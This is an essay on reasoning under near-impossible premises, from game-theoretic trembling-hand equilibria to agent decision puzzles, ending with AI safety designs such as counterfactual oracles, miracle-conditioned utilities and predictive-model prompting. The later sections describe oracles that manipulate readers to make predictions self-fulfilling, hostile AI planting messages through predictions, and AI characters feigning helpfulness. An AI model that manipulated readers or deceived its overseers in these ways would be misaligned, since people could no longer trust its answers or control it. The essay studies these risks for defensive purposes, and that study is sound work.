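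The difference matters when the stakes are high. An operator who follows the list will never pay a penny for cover, however large the possible loss, because the penny counts on the first level and the loss does not. But if the chance of a double failure is really one in a billion, a possible loss of £50 million averages out to 5p, so cover for a penny is worth buying. Similarly, a planner who treated the one in 730,000 chance of an eruption at Yellowstone as infinitesimal would spend nothing on preparing for it if the money had any other use.

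The operator could return to ordinary probabilities by replacing ε with a real number, such as 0.001. A single failure then has a probability of one in a thousand and a double failure one in a million. If the sensor has failed, the probability that the machine has failed too is about 0.001, close to the list's answer of 0. But the same list also represents a double failure with a probability of 1,000ε². If ε is 0.001, a double failure is then as likely as a single one, and the probability that the machine has failed too rises to 0.53.

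## Trembling hands: treating excluded actions as rare mistakes

Replacing ε with 0.001 turned the operator's list back into ordinary probabilities. Game theorists often work in the opposite direction, starting with small ordinary probabilities, applying the ratio rule while it still works, and then letting the probabilities shrink to zero.

Game theorists treat excluded actions as rare mistakes because the standard solution of a game, the Nash equilibrium, excludes most of the moves that the rules allow. Each player has a strategy, which is a plan for every situation that could arise. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best reply to the others. Some situations never arise if everyone follows their strategy, but players may avoid those situations because of what a player would do in them.

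Hammond gives an example with two players who always receive the same payoff. The first player can stop, which gives each of them 1, or continue, which lets the second player choose between 2 each and 0 each. The sensible outcome is 2 each, but there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the first player stops because the second plans to choose 0. That plan is absurd, but it doesn't lower the second player's payoff, because the choice never comes up. The ratio rule can't correct the plan either, because continuing has probability zero in this equilibrium.

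The economist Reinhard Selten first dealt with such cases in 1965. He required the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, which is any later part of the game that the players could treat as a game in its own right. The second player's choice is a subgame, and its only equilibrium is to choose 2. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten conceded that this requirement, now called subgame perfection, does not solve some difficulties about unreached parts of a game.

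### Shrinking the mistakes to zero

Suppose a newcomer to a market can stay out, enter after careful preparation, or enter unprepared. The incumbent sees that the newcomer has entered, but has to decide whether to cut its price before it can tell which kind of entry it faces. These are invented payoffs, with the newcomer's first:

| Newcomer's move | Incumbent holds its price | Incumbent cuts its price |
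|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Enter prepared | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Enter unprepared | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |

If a newcomer enters, the incumbent gets 2 if it holds its price. If it cuts its price, it gets 3 against an unprepared newcomer and 0 against a prepared one, so cutting is better only if the probability that the newcomer is prepared is below 1/3.

In one equilibrium the newcomer enters prepared and the incumbent holds its price. In another the newcomer stays out because the incumbent would cut. Subgame perfection cannot exclude the second, because the incumbent doesn't know which entry it faces and so its decision does not begin a subgame. Selten's 1975 test, trembling-hand perfection, works as follows:

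1. Give every excluded action a small positive probability, as if players sometimes chose it by mistake.
2. Use the ratio rule to work out what each player should believe after each move. This is now possible everywhere, because every move has a positive probability.
3. Check that each player's plan is still a best reply.
4. Let the probabilities of the mistakes shrink to zero. The equilibrium is perfect if, for at least one way of shrinking them, the plans remain best replies throughout.

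If the newcomer enters by mistake with probability e unprepared and probability e prepared, the incumbent's belief that the newcomer is prepared is e/(e + e), or 1/2, however small e becomes. If the probability of entering prepared is e² instead, the belief is e²/(e + e²) = e/(1 + e), which shrinks to 0 as e does.

| Chance of entering prepared | Chance of entering unprepared | Belief in the limit that the newcomer is prepared | Incumbent's best reply |
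|---|---|---|---|
| e | e | 1/2 | Hold |
| e | e² | 1 | Hold |
| e² | e | 0 | Cut |
| e | 3e | 1/4 | Cut |

Other ratios produce every number in between. Since one suitable sequence is enough, staying out passes the test. But this result depends on how common each mistake is assumed to be. If the two mistakes are equally common, the incumbent should hold its price, and the newcomer should then enter. The equilibrium itself can't show which assumption is right, because neither mistake ever happens in it.

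Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium, so the test never rules out every equilibrium.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made the beliefs explicit. Their solution specifies a strategy for each player and a belief at every point where someone has to move, including points the players never reach. Each decision must be part of the best plan for the rest of the game, given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning that a single sequence of increasingly rare mistakes must generate all of them. For example, if a supplier, like the incumbent, hears only that the newcomer has entered, both must assign the same probability to the newcomer being prepared.

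In a sequential equilibrium, the mistakes affect only the players' beliefs. Strategies need not be best replies while mistakes still have positive probability, so a player may decline a precaution against another player's mistake even if taking it has no downside. Such a strategy would fail Selten's test. According to Hammond, Roger Myerson later used the same kind of limit to define probabilities conditional on every possible event. With finitely many states, this gives a Popper function in which only contradictions are abnormal.

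Players may also have to allow for their own mistakes. Someone who can collect £1 now, or wait and then choose between £1 and nothing, should collect it now if they might choose wrongly later. If they allow only for other people's mistakes, waiting is just as good. Selten's definition allows for mistakes in every decision, including the player's own later ones, while quasi-perfect equilibrium allows only for the mistakes of others. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that an equilibrium of one kind need not be an equilibrium of the other, and propose a stricter kind that combines the two.

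### Making costly mistakes rarer

Myerson's proper equilibrium, introduced in 1978, restricts how likely mistakes can be relative to each other. If one mistake would give a player a lower payoff than another, the worse mistake's probability must be at most e times the other's, so their ratio approaches zero as e shrinks toward zero.

Suppose the newcomer stays out and the incumbent would respond to entry by cutting its price. Entering prepared would leave the newcomer 2 worse off than staying out, and entering unprepared would leave it 1 worse off. An unprepared entry is then infinitely more likely than a prepared one, so the incumbent is right to cut its price, and staying out is a proper equilibrium. Now suppose that a price war would leave an unprepared newcomer with −1 instead of 1. Entering unprepared is now the worse mistake, so the incumbent should be certain that a newcomer who enters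 is prepared. It should therefore hold its price, and staying out is no longer a proper equilibrium. Changing one payoff, for a move that nobody expected, has raised the incumbent's probability that an entrant is prepared from 0 to 1.

People probably take more care to avoid serious mistakes, but Myerson's rule requires much more than that. With the original payoffs, if prepared entries were 40 per cent rarer than unprepared ones, the incumbent would assign a probability of 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, to the newcomer being prepared, and should still hold its price. The likelihood of some mistakes may not depend on how serious they are at all. A clerk who ticks the wrong box on a form, for example, may be as likely to make a serious error as a minor one.

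### A surprise as a signal

The incumbent could also assume that the newcomer entered on purpose. With the original payoffs, entering unprepared gives the newcomer 1, less than the 2 from staying out, whatever the incumbent does. A newcomer that entered deliberately must therefore be prepared and must expect the incumbent to hold its price. The incumbent should then hold it, and a newcomer that foresees this should enter. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. In this game it makes the incumbent certain that the newcomer is prepared, whereas in the proper equilibrium where the newcomer stays out, the incumbent is certain that a newcomer that enters is unprepared.

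Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, list three conditions that seem necessary for an equilibrium to be stable. Two of them are backward induction, which means working back from the end of the game, and iterated dominance. Iterated dominance leads to the same conclusion as the argument from deliberate entry. Entering unprepared is dominated, so it is deleted first. Cutting the price is then never better than holding it, and is sometimes worse, so it is deleted too. Entering prepared now gives the newcomer 3, compared with 2 for staying out.

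Their third condition, invariance, requires that the solution not depend on how one draws the game. The version in which a price war leaves an unprepared newcomer with −1 can be drawn in two ways. In the first, the newcomer decides whether to enter and then whether to prepare. Preparing is better at the second step whatever the incumbent does, so even a newcomer that entered by mistake would prepare. The incumbent should therefore hold its price, and staying out fails the test for sequential equilibrium. In the second, the newcomer makes a single choice among three options, and staying out passes because the incumbent may believe that the newcomer slipped into an unprepared entry. The two drawings have the same options and payoffs and differ only in how many slips an unprepared entry takes, two in the first and one in the second.

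*Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) builds on a formal account of forward induction that Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi published in 2002. A player *strongly believes* a hypothesis H if they are certain of it at the start and remain certain after every observation compatible with it, so that P(H|E) = 1 for every observation E that does not rule out H. An incumbent that strongly believes the newcomer is rational must conclude that an entry was deliberate, since entering prepared could be rational. The full account requires players to be rational, to strongly believe that the others are rational, to strongly believe that the others reason in this way too, and so on.

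Battigalli and Friedenberg study what this reasoning implies for different sets of beliefs the players might hold. Suppose everyone in the industry takes for granted that newcomers expect a price war. No rational newcomer with that expectation would enter. If one does, its entry contradicts what the incumbent strongly believed, and strong belief places no limit on what the incumbent should think next. Staying out is then a possible outcome again. A player therefore has to decide which other assumptions to keep in order to read a surprising move as a signal.

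A player can also prefer deliberate explanations without ruling out slips. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, defines a cautious version of strong belief that uses infinitesimal probabilities, so players can favour the explanation that makes the most sense of an opponent's move without ruling anything out.

### A slip, or a different kind of player

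The centipede game comes from a 1981 paper by the economist Robert Rosenthal, who argued that players should assign a probability to every later choice and then work backwards. In the version below, Maya and Tom alternate turns, and on each turn the player either takes the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes.

| How the game ends | Maya gets | Tom gets |
|---|---|---|
| Maya takes at move 1 | £4 | £1 |
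| Tom takes at move 2 | £2 | £8 |
| Maya takes at move 3 | £16 | £4 |
| Tom takes at move 4 | £8 | £32 |
| Nobody takes | £64 | £16 |

At move 4, Tom does better by taking £32 than by passing and getting £16. Maya expects this, so she should take £16 at move 3. Tom should therefore take £8 at move 2, and Maya should take £4 at move 1. Both would be better off if they passed until the end, but backward induction predicts that the game ends at move 1.

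Suppose Maya passes at move 1. If it was a slip, she will take at move 3, so Tom would get only £4 by passing and should take £8 now. But she may instead be someone who always passes, in which case Tom should pass and collect £32 at move 4. He does better by passing if the chance that she will pass again is above one in seven.

That chance depends mainly on the ratio between two small probabilities, that a person always passes and that anyone else slips on a given move. If one person in a thousand always passes, and everyone else slips once in a thousand moves, the two explanations are about equally likely and Tom should pass. If slips are a hundred times as common as habitual passers, he should take. Both probabilities could be a thousand times smaller without changing his decision. Like Jaynes's dead hypotheses, the possibility of a habitual passer matters only after something surprising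 has happened.

In Selten's theory, mistakes at different moves are independent, as though a separate agent made each of Maya's decisions, so one slip is no evidence that she will slip again. Rothe objects that in theories of this kind, players keep regarding their opponents as rational even after seeing them depart from rational play. The objection is stronger in a longer game. Five passes by Maya would require five independent slips, which have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ if each has a chance of one in a thousand. Even if only one person in a billion always passes, it is a million times more likely that Maya is such a person than that she slipped five times.

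Defenders of independent slips can reply that any move can be explained by inventing a strange kind of player. If players may have slight doubts about one another's payoffs, and nothing limits what those doubts are, one can defend every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. A second reply is that Maya could exploit Tom's reasoning. If he passes whenever she does, an ordinary Maya should pass at move 1 and take £16 at move 3, so her first pass is weaker evidence that she always passes. But this reply also weakens the prediction it is meant to defend, because it gives an ordinary Maya a reason to pass.

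Forward induction suggests a third explanation, that Maya is rational and passed because she hoped Tom would pass too. If she also thinks Tom is rational, she expects him to take at move 4, so she will take at move 3. Tom should therefore take now, as he should if she had passed by mistake. Treating a surprising move as deliberate does not always favour the more trusting reply.

The two opposing explanations are mathematically closer than they look. If Maya's mistakes apply to whole plans instead of single moves, she may mistakenly adopt the plan of always passing and then carry it out faithfully. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, considers games in which payoffs differ slightly from those in the original and a few players follow fixed behaviour. For almost all payoffs, the equilibria that such games approximate are the same as those that survive mistakes in whole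 plans. The two explanations differ mostly in whether one mistake makes another more likely, and observing more games in which Maya takes at once would not settle that.

### An agent that is certain of its own choice

An agent comparing its options also has to predict what would follow from actions it won't take. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It is also part of the world it models, so it may be able to predict its own choice. If it is certain it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, and its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is undefined. If its software assigns that payoff a value below 5, the agent will take the $5, just as it predicted.

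Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it proves such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", and suppose that S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent does not take the $10. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can prove this too. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. The agent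 therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

The second half of S fails as a prediction because the agent treats its premise as a contradiction, and everything follows from a contradiction. An abnormal condition in a Popper function fails for the same reason. More time to think does not help, since the agent's choice makes the statement true.

People seldom have this trouble. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may struggle to imagine taking the $5, and may conclude that they would do so only if they were blind. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this strange prediction is harmless because the person still takes the $10. The same kind of prediction is harmful when it concerns the better option.

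### The cosmic ray

No real machine can be completely certain of its next action, because its hardware might fail. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain why this uncertainty does not solve the problem. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the better action, it has been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the worse action can look preferable. Demski and Garrabrant retell the example with two paths, where the agent always goes left because it would have to be insane to go right.

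*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a numerical example. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and the agent then needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent expects to take the $1, taking the $100 almost certainly means that a ray has struck, for a net loss of $900. An evidential decision theorist values an act by what is probable given that act, and so takes the $1.

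The agent's prediction is coherent, and as an indicative supposition it is also accurate, because this agent takes the $100 only when a ray has struck. But expecting to take the $100 would also have made itself true, so an agent that started with that expectation would be equally coherent and accurate, and $99 richer.

A defender of evidential decision theory can blame the world model, whose expectation of the $1 had no good basis. An undecided agent would not have the problem, since a ray would be about equally likely to explain either choice. But once the agent has the bad expectation, experience will never correct it.

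Causal decision theorists avoid the trap by using a subjunctive supposition, which leaves the probability of a cosmic ray unchanged, so taking the $100 is clearly the better option. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, a post by Jessica Taylor, raises a difficulty for this approach too. In a deterministic world, the agent could take a different action only if some physical law were violated, and that violation might have other important consequences.

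### Exploring on purpose

If the agent sometimes takes the $100 for ordinary reasons, taking it is weaker evidence of a cosmic ray. Let a be the probability that it takes the $100 without being struck, and c the probability that a ray makes it do so. The expected payoff given that it takes the $100 is

100 − 1,000 × c/(a + c).

This is above $1 if a is more than about nine times c. If the chance of a ray is one in a billion, the agent only needs to take the $100 at random once in a hundred million choices. But if a shrinks to zero while c stays fixed, the expected payoff falls back to −$900. As with the incumbent's belief about the newcomer, the answer depends on which of two unlikely causes is more common.

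The plain five-and-ten problem has no cosmic rays, so any positive probability of taking the $10 gives the right answer. Taylor uses this to design an evidential agent that accepts a set of beliefs only if that set is the limit of beliefs that leave every possibility open. Taylor proves that such an agent takes the $10, and compares the method to trembling-hand perfection. For three or more actions, Taylor splits the agent into a chain of smaller agents that each make one choice, but according to a later note in the post, the chain sometimes fails.

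A limit of this kind makes the conditional prediction well defined, but it gives no evidence about what the action would lead to. To get evidence, the agent has to try the action. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent actually takes each action with some small probability. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its usual ones. They suggest a rule under which an agent that becomes too sure of its next action takes a different one. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* calls the counterpart for agents that rely on proofs the "chicken rule". Under this rule, if an agent can prove that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action, so no consistent proof system can prove in advance that an action is excluded.

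An agent has to explore an action often enough to learn what follows from it. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* warns that predictions conditional on an action become less accurate when the agent almost never takes it, as the bound d/P(E) would suggest. An agent that explores an action once in a thousand choices needs about 100,000 choices to see 100 examples. That may be acceptable for choosing between banknotes, but a pilot cannot find out what would happen if she ditched in the river by trying it on one flight in a thousand.

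### When exploring differs from deciding

Even plentiful exploration can mislead an agent, because an action's outcome may depend on whether it was an experiment or normal behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores at random and applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who would not steal. The interviewer may still hire an agent that steals only as a rare experiment, either because the theft is unpredictable or because there seems no point in punishing a single lapse. The agent then concludes from experience that stealing is profitable. If it made stealing part of its normal behaviour, the interviewer would see this in the code and reject it.

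The error can also make an action look worse than it is. In one version of a puzzle called Troll Bridge, a troll destroys the bridge under anyone who crosses as a random experiment, but lets everyone else cross safely. An agent that crosses only as an experiment sees the bridge collapse every time, so it never chooses to cross. Experimenting more often would not help, because the troll would destroy the bridge on those crossings too.

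One reply is that the agent should compare policies instead of single acts. The would-be guard should ask how interviewers treat applicants disposed to steal, and the traveller should ask what happens to people who routinely cross. Updateless decision theory takes this approach by recommending whatever an earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant think it handles many such problems well, but it requires the earlier self to have foreseen every possible situation, and a realistic agent sometimes thinks of new ones.

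Demski has since defended conditional probabilities. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* concludes that what an agent expects to follow from an action should equal what it expects given that it takes the action. One argument is that an agent that breaks this rule can lose money on bets. Suppose an agent thinks before its decision that a cosmic ray is very likely given that it takes the $100, but treats a ray as very unlikely while comparing its options. Before the decision, a bookmaker can sell the agent a bet on the ray at a high price, with the bet cancelled if the agent takes the $1. During the decision, the bookmaker can buy the bet back at a low price. The agent then loses money whenever it takes the $100.

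The argument applies only to actions with a positive probability. The bets may also change what the agent does. If a bet makes the $100 more attractive, the agent may deliberately take the money, and taking it is then no longer a sign of damage. Smaller stakes make this less likely but may not always prevent it.

In the essay, Demski also accepts that agents of this kind behave foolishly at Troll Bridge. He proposes that an agent should calculate the two expectations separately and ensure they agree in real situations, while letting them differ in some hypothetical ones. He had not yet found a concrete way to build such an agent.

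## AI designs that depend on predictions under improbable premises

The agents in the five-and-ten problem ran into improbable premises by accident, when they considered actions they were sure not to take. Some AI researchers put such premises into their designs on purpose, because they want a system to act, or answer questions, as if something almost impossible were true, without giving it false beliefs.

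### Caring only about a miracle

Suppose people want an AI system to plan as if a second AI will never be switched on, although they intend to switch it on. They may be unable to deceive the first system if it is cleverer than they are. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested changing what the system values instead of what it believes.

In Armstrong's example, a signal travels down a wire that passes through a noisy gas. On extremely rare occasions, the gas molecules happen to wipe out the signal and replace it with a random one, which Armstrong calls a thermodynamic miracle. The second AI switches on if it receives a particular 100-bit code and erases itself if it receives anything else. People send the correct code. The first AI's utility is a constant C in every world where no miracle happens, whatever it does.

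Let X be the miracle, and let U(a) be the expected utility of an act a given X. The overall expected utility of a is

P(not X) × C + P(X) × U(a).

Armstrong assumes that the AI cannot make the miracle more or less likely. The first term is then the same for every act, and the difference between two acts a and b is P(X) × [U(a) − U(b)]. The AI prefers the act with the higher U whether X has a probability of one in ten or one in 10⁴⁰, so it acts as if X were certain. Given X, the wire delivers 100 random bits, which match the code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The AI therefore plans for a future without the second AI.

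In reality the code almost certainly arrives unchanged, as the first AI predicted, and the second AI switches on. Once the first AI detects this, the only remaining worlds in which its utility varies are those where the molecules replaced the code with an identical copy. The second AI is running in those worlds too, so the first AI now takes it into account. The first AI had predicted that it would probably have to change its plans, but it had no reason to prepare, because its utility is constant in nearly all the worlds where the change happens.

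The method works only while the AI assigns X a positive probability. If the AI became certain that no miracle had happened, or rounded the probability down to zero, every act would have utility C and the AI would have no reason to choose one over another.

Although P(X) cancels out of the decision, it remains in the error bound d/P(X), and everything the AI does depends on its predictions given X. A capable agent would also consider what else is likely to be true if a miracle has happened. Suppose that chance produces a miracle with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ (an invented figure), and that the utility function identifies miracles by the reading of a device on the wire. If the device gives a false alarm one time in a billion, a false alarm is 10³¹ times as likely as a miracle. The original code still gets through after a false alarm, so the AI would plan for the second AI to be running, the opposite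 of what the designers wanted.

Even if designers define the miracle strictly as a chance event in the gas, the AI may plan for a world with different physics. Suppose it gives a probability of one in a trillion to a theory on which gases overwrite signals one time in a thousand. Given X, that theory is 10²⁵ times as probable as ordinary physics. Armstrong also advises designers to consider how people would react to a real miracle, since the AI certainly will. Engineers who had sent the right code and found that the second AI had erased itself would presumably investigate, and might build another.

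Armstrong sketched a second version that needs no gas. A perfect predictor works out which of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible signals the AI considers least likely, and sends that one. If several tie, it sends the first in numerical order. The AI then has to consider all the signals equally likely, because raising its probability for any of them would stop the predictor from sending it. People who know the rule can be sure the signal will be a hundred zeros. Armstrong trusts the gas version more, partly because a real AI might not spread its probabilities quite evenly.

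The physical version does not need an event as rare as a miracle, because P(X) cancels. If a device replaced the code at random one time in a million, the AI would have the same preferences, and the right code would still almost always get through. A false alarm with a probability of one in a billion would then hardly matter.

### An oracle whose answers sometimes go unread

Armstrong's other design uses a random device of this kind. An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that only answers questions. If people reward it for accuracy, it may do well by changing the world to fit its answers. For example, a trusted oracle that predicts a company's collapse may frighten investors into causing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes:

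1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. With a small probability e, a random device hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, then scores the answer.
3. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and its operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in the question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The expected reward is e, the probability of erasure, times the expected score given erasure. e does not affect which answer is best, just as P(X) did not affect the choice of act. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Since an unread answer cannot influence F, the oracle cannot increase its reward by manipulating its readers, provided that it cannot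 tamper with the automatic system and tries to maximize only its reward for the current question.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company made between 0 and 25. If it was published, the company made 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw the prediction, the trained network correctly predicts 6, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8. The only prediction that would come true once published is 10.5, because 4.2 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The network therefore accurately predicts what a company would make if nobody saw the prediction, which is slightly different from what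 most investors would want to know.

The design has a clear advantage over training on past data. The oracle answers before anyone knows whether the device will erase the answer, so the scored questions are a random sample of all the questions people ask it.

That sample takes time to collect, as it does for an agent that explores at random. If e is the probability that an answer is scored instead of shown to the operators, scoring n answers takes about n/e runs. For a thousand scored answers, that means a million runs if e is one in a thousand. If e is one in ten, 10,000 runs are enough, but the operators can't read a tenth of the answers. Scoring can also be slow, since a prediction of a share price in three months can't be scored until then.

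An erasure also tests answers only under the premise that nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. Nobody can arrange some premises, such as an eruption at Yellowstone next year. To score an answer about the eruption's consequences, the operators would need an erasure and an eruption in the same year. If they asked once a year and e were one in a thousand, that would happen about once in 730 million years.

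### Other oracles and later systems

People who need an answer may be frustrated when it is erased and ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that operators would follow this rule. Operators would probably rephrase the question or break it into parts, which would reveal the content of the hidden answer.

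Two companies could also each run an oracle without coordinating. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of two AI developers who both ask about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if its own answer were hidden, but takes into account that people will read the other's. Suppose, with the invented profits above, that people react to either oracle's prediction in the same way. If the second oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8 when the device erases the first oracle's answer, so the first oracle learns to predict 7.8. The second then learns to predict 8.88, and their predictions approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that each design was meant to avoid.

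If the erasures are independent and e is one in a thousand, both answers are erased only once in a million questions. The two companies could fix this by using the same random device, so that either both answers are erased or neither is, but they would have to know about each other and cooperate.

Other critics worry about messages from future AI systems. Suppose someone asks the oracle to predict the text of a research paper that will appear in twenty years. If a hostile AI exists by then, it could write the paper itself, knowing that people read the oracle's prediction of it twenty years earlier in the history where the device did not erase the answer. The AI would gain nothing in its own world, where nobody read the prediction, and would have to sacrifice something there to influence a world that, from its point of view, never came about. Few agents might be willing to do that, and some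 of the people who discussed the danger thought such oracles could still be worth using.

Limiting the oracle's possible answers reduces the risk of a harmful message. A share price, for example, leaves far less room for one than a research paper does. Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper also describes a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe.

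### Why decision markets randomise

Economists have found the same need for random choices in decision markets, where traders bet on what will happen under each option and the organisers cancel all bets on the options they do not choose. Suppose a company will build on whichever of two sites the market rates more likely to succeed. The market gives site A an 80 per cent chance of success and site B 78 per cent. The last trader knows that 80 per cent is right for A, but that B's real chance is 50 per cent.

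If the trader only corrects B's price, the company builds on A, cancels the bets on B and pays the trader nothing. The trader does better by correcting B to 50 per cent and also pushing A down to 40 per cent. The company then builds on B, the worse site, and the trader profits from having corrected B's price. The trader loses nothing on the false price for A because the company cancels those bets.

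*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues about decision markets whose prices are used to choose between options. Traders in such a market have a strict incentive to be honest if and only if the choice is random and every option has some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that the organisers can still favour the option with the best forecast. They can keep the incentives equal by dividing each payment by the probability that the chosen option had of being chosen. Payments for an option with a 1 per cent chance are then multiplied by a hundred if it is chosen, so lying about it loses a trader as much on average as lying about the favourite.

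The drawback of stochastic decision rules, according to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), is that the organisers must sometimes take an action with a worse forecast. When an oracle's answer is erased, only that answer is lost, but a company that builds on the wrong site one time in a hundred could lose a great deal of money.

Randomisation also deals with the difference between indicative and subjunctive suppositions. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for using conditional markets to make decisions, a system he calls futarchy. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objected in 2025 that prices in such markets reflect what tends to accompany a decision rather than what the decision would cause. In one of the post's examples, traders bet on Tesla's share price if the company fires Elon Musk as chief executive. If Tesla's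 board would fire him only after a disaster, the price given a firing will be low even if a new chief executive would do better. If a lottery makes the decision, a firing is no longer a sign of disaster.

Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. In *Decision Selection Bias* he accepts that this seems expensive and suggests a cheaper form, in which an organisation sometimes cancels, at random, a change it was about to make, rather than sometimes making a change that nobody wanted. He also argues that the problem arises only when decision-makers know something that the prices do not reflect, so they could let the market decide directly or trade in it themselves. But letting the market decide does not remove the incentive to lie about site A.

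Some researchers have found ways to avoid randomising. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two or more predictors compete, and scores each by how far it beats the others. If a rival is equally well informed and honest, a predictor can't raise its score by steering the decision towards an option it knows more about. The paper proves that predictors in such a contest have no incentive to influence the choice, so the decision-maker can take the best action. However, competition produces no evidence about the actions nobody takes, so two predictors with the same mistaken view of an untried action would never be penalised for it.

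### Prompts from an unusual world

Users can give a language model a premise without ever making it true. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider models that are best understood as predicting what their data sources, or "cameras", would show. A prompt then works as a set of observations. The model infers what kind of world would produce them and predicts what the cameras would show next. The researchers hope to obtain useful work, such as AI safety research, by describing a world in which people have done it.

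*Conditioning Generative Models*, an earlier post by Adam Jermyn, gives an ambitious example. The prompt describes a world that banned research on machine learning capabilities in 2000, made chips with more than 10,000 transistors controlled substances, and spent 2 per cent of its output on making AI safe. After 2,000 years of this, researchers publish a textbook on aligning superhuman AI, and others spend a century checking its proofs. The prompt ends by introducing the contents of the textbook, which the model has to write.

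Such a premise is extremely improbable, so explanations that the user never intended can become the most likely ones. Hubinger and colleagues discuss several:

| What the model may infer | What it may then write | Main remedy | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is fiction or a joke | A story about a textbook | Add supporting observations, and label training texts with their dates and web addresses | More detail makes the premise less probable, and labels can be false |
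| Someone wrote the text as a prompt | A longer prompt | Train the model to treat a prompt as if its contents had really appeared in the data | Nobody knows how to ensure that a model generalises this way |
| An AI wrote the text | Whatever that AI would write, perhaps to manipulate readers | Describe a world where powerful AI is unlikely | Limits what users can ask for |
| The data come from a simulation | Almost anything the simulation's creators want | Keep premises likely, and give the model a fixed, physical idea of its cameras | May require tools for inspecting the model's internal workings |

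They regard the possibility that the model will imitate another AI as a major danger. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a computer. Similarly, as AI systems improve, a prompt that describes brilliant research becomes stronger evidence of an AI author. The model could cause harm by imitating such an author even if it isn't superintelligent itself. Even a person doing their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write should not be trusted.

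A simple calculation shows how improbable a premise can safely be. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to there already being a hostile superintelligence that would fake whatever observations the user describes. The other explanation for those observations is that people really produced them.

| Probability that people produce the observations | Probability of the hostile AI, given the observations |
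|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

This is the same reversal that revived Jaynes's dead hypotheses. The figures hold only if the hostile AI would certainly stage these observations. If it would do so only one time in a thousand, users could safely use premises a thousand times less probable. Hubinger and colleagues make this qualification, but they also warn that the limit depends on the model's beliefs, which may differ from the user's. For example, a user might prompt the model with a nuclear war that destroyed the chip industry, since that would make later AI less likely, and consider the premise fairly probable. If the model considers the war less likely than an AI already being in control, the prompt increases the risk instead of reducing it.

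### Making the premise more plausible

Jermyn's post shows how to make a premise more probable by specifying less. One of his prompts is a trap for an AI character that may only be pretending to be helpful. In the first version, all of humanity promises to hand over its weapons and factories to any superhuman AI. A hostile character might find this suspicious and keep pretending. In the second version, only the leaders of one country make the offer, in return for help in destroying an enemy. The third version specifies only that an AI has opportunities to gain power by harming people. Each version is compatible with more possible worlds than the one before. The model fills in the most probable details, so the user has less control over which world it describes.

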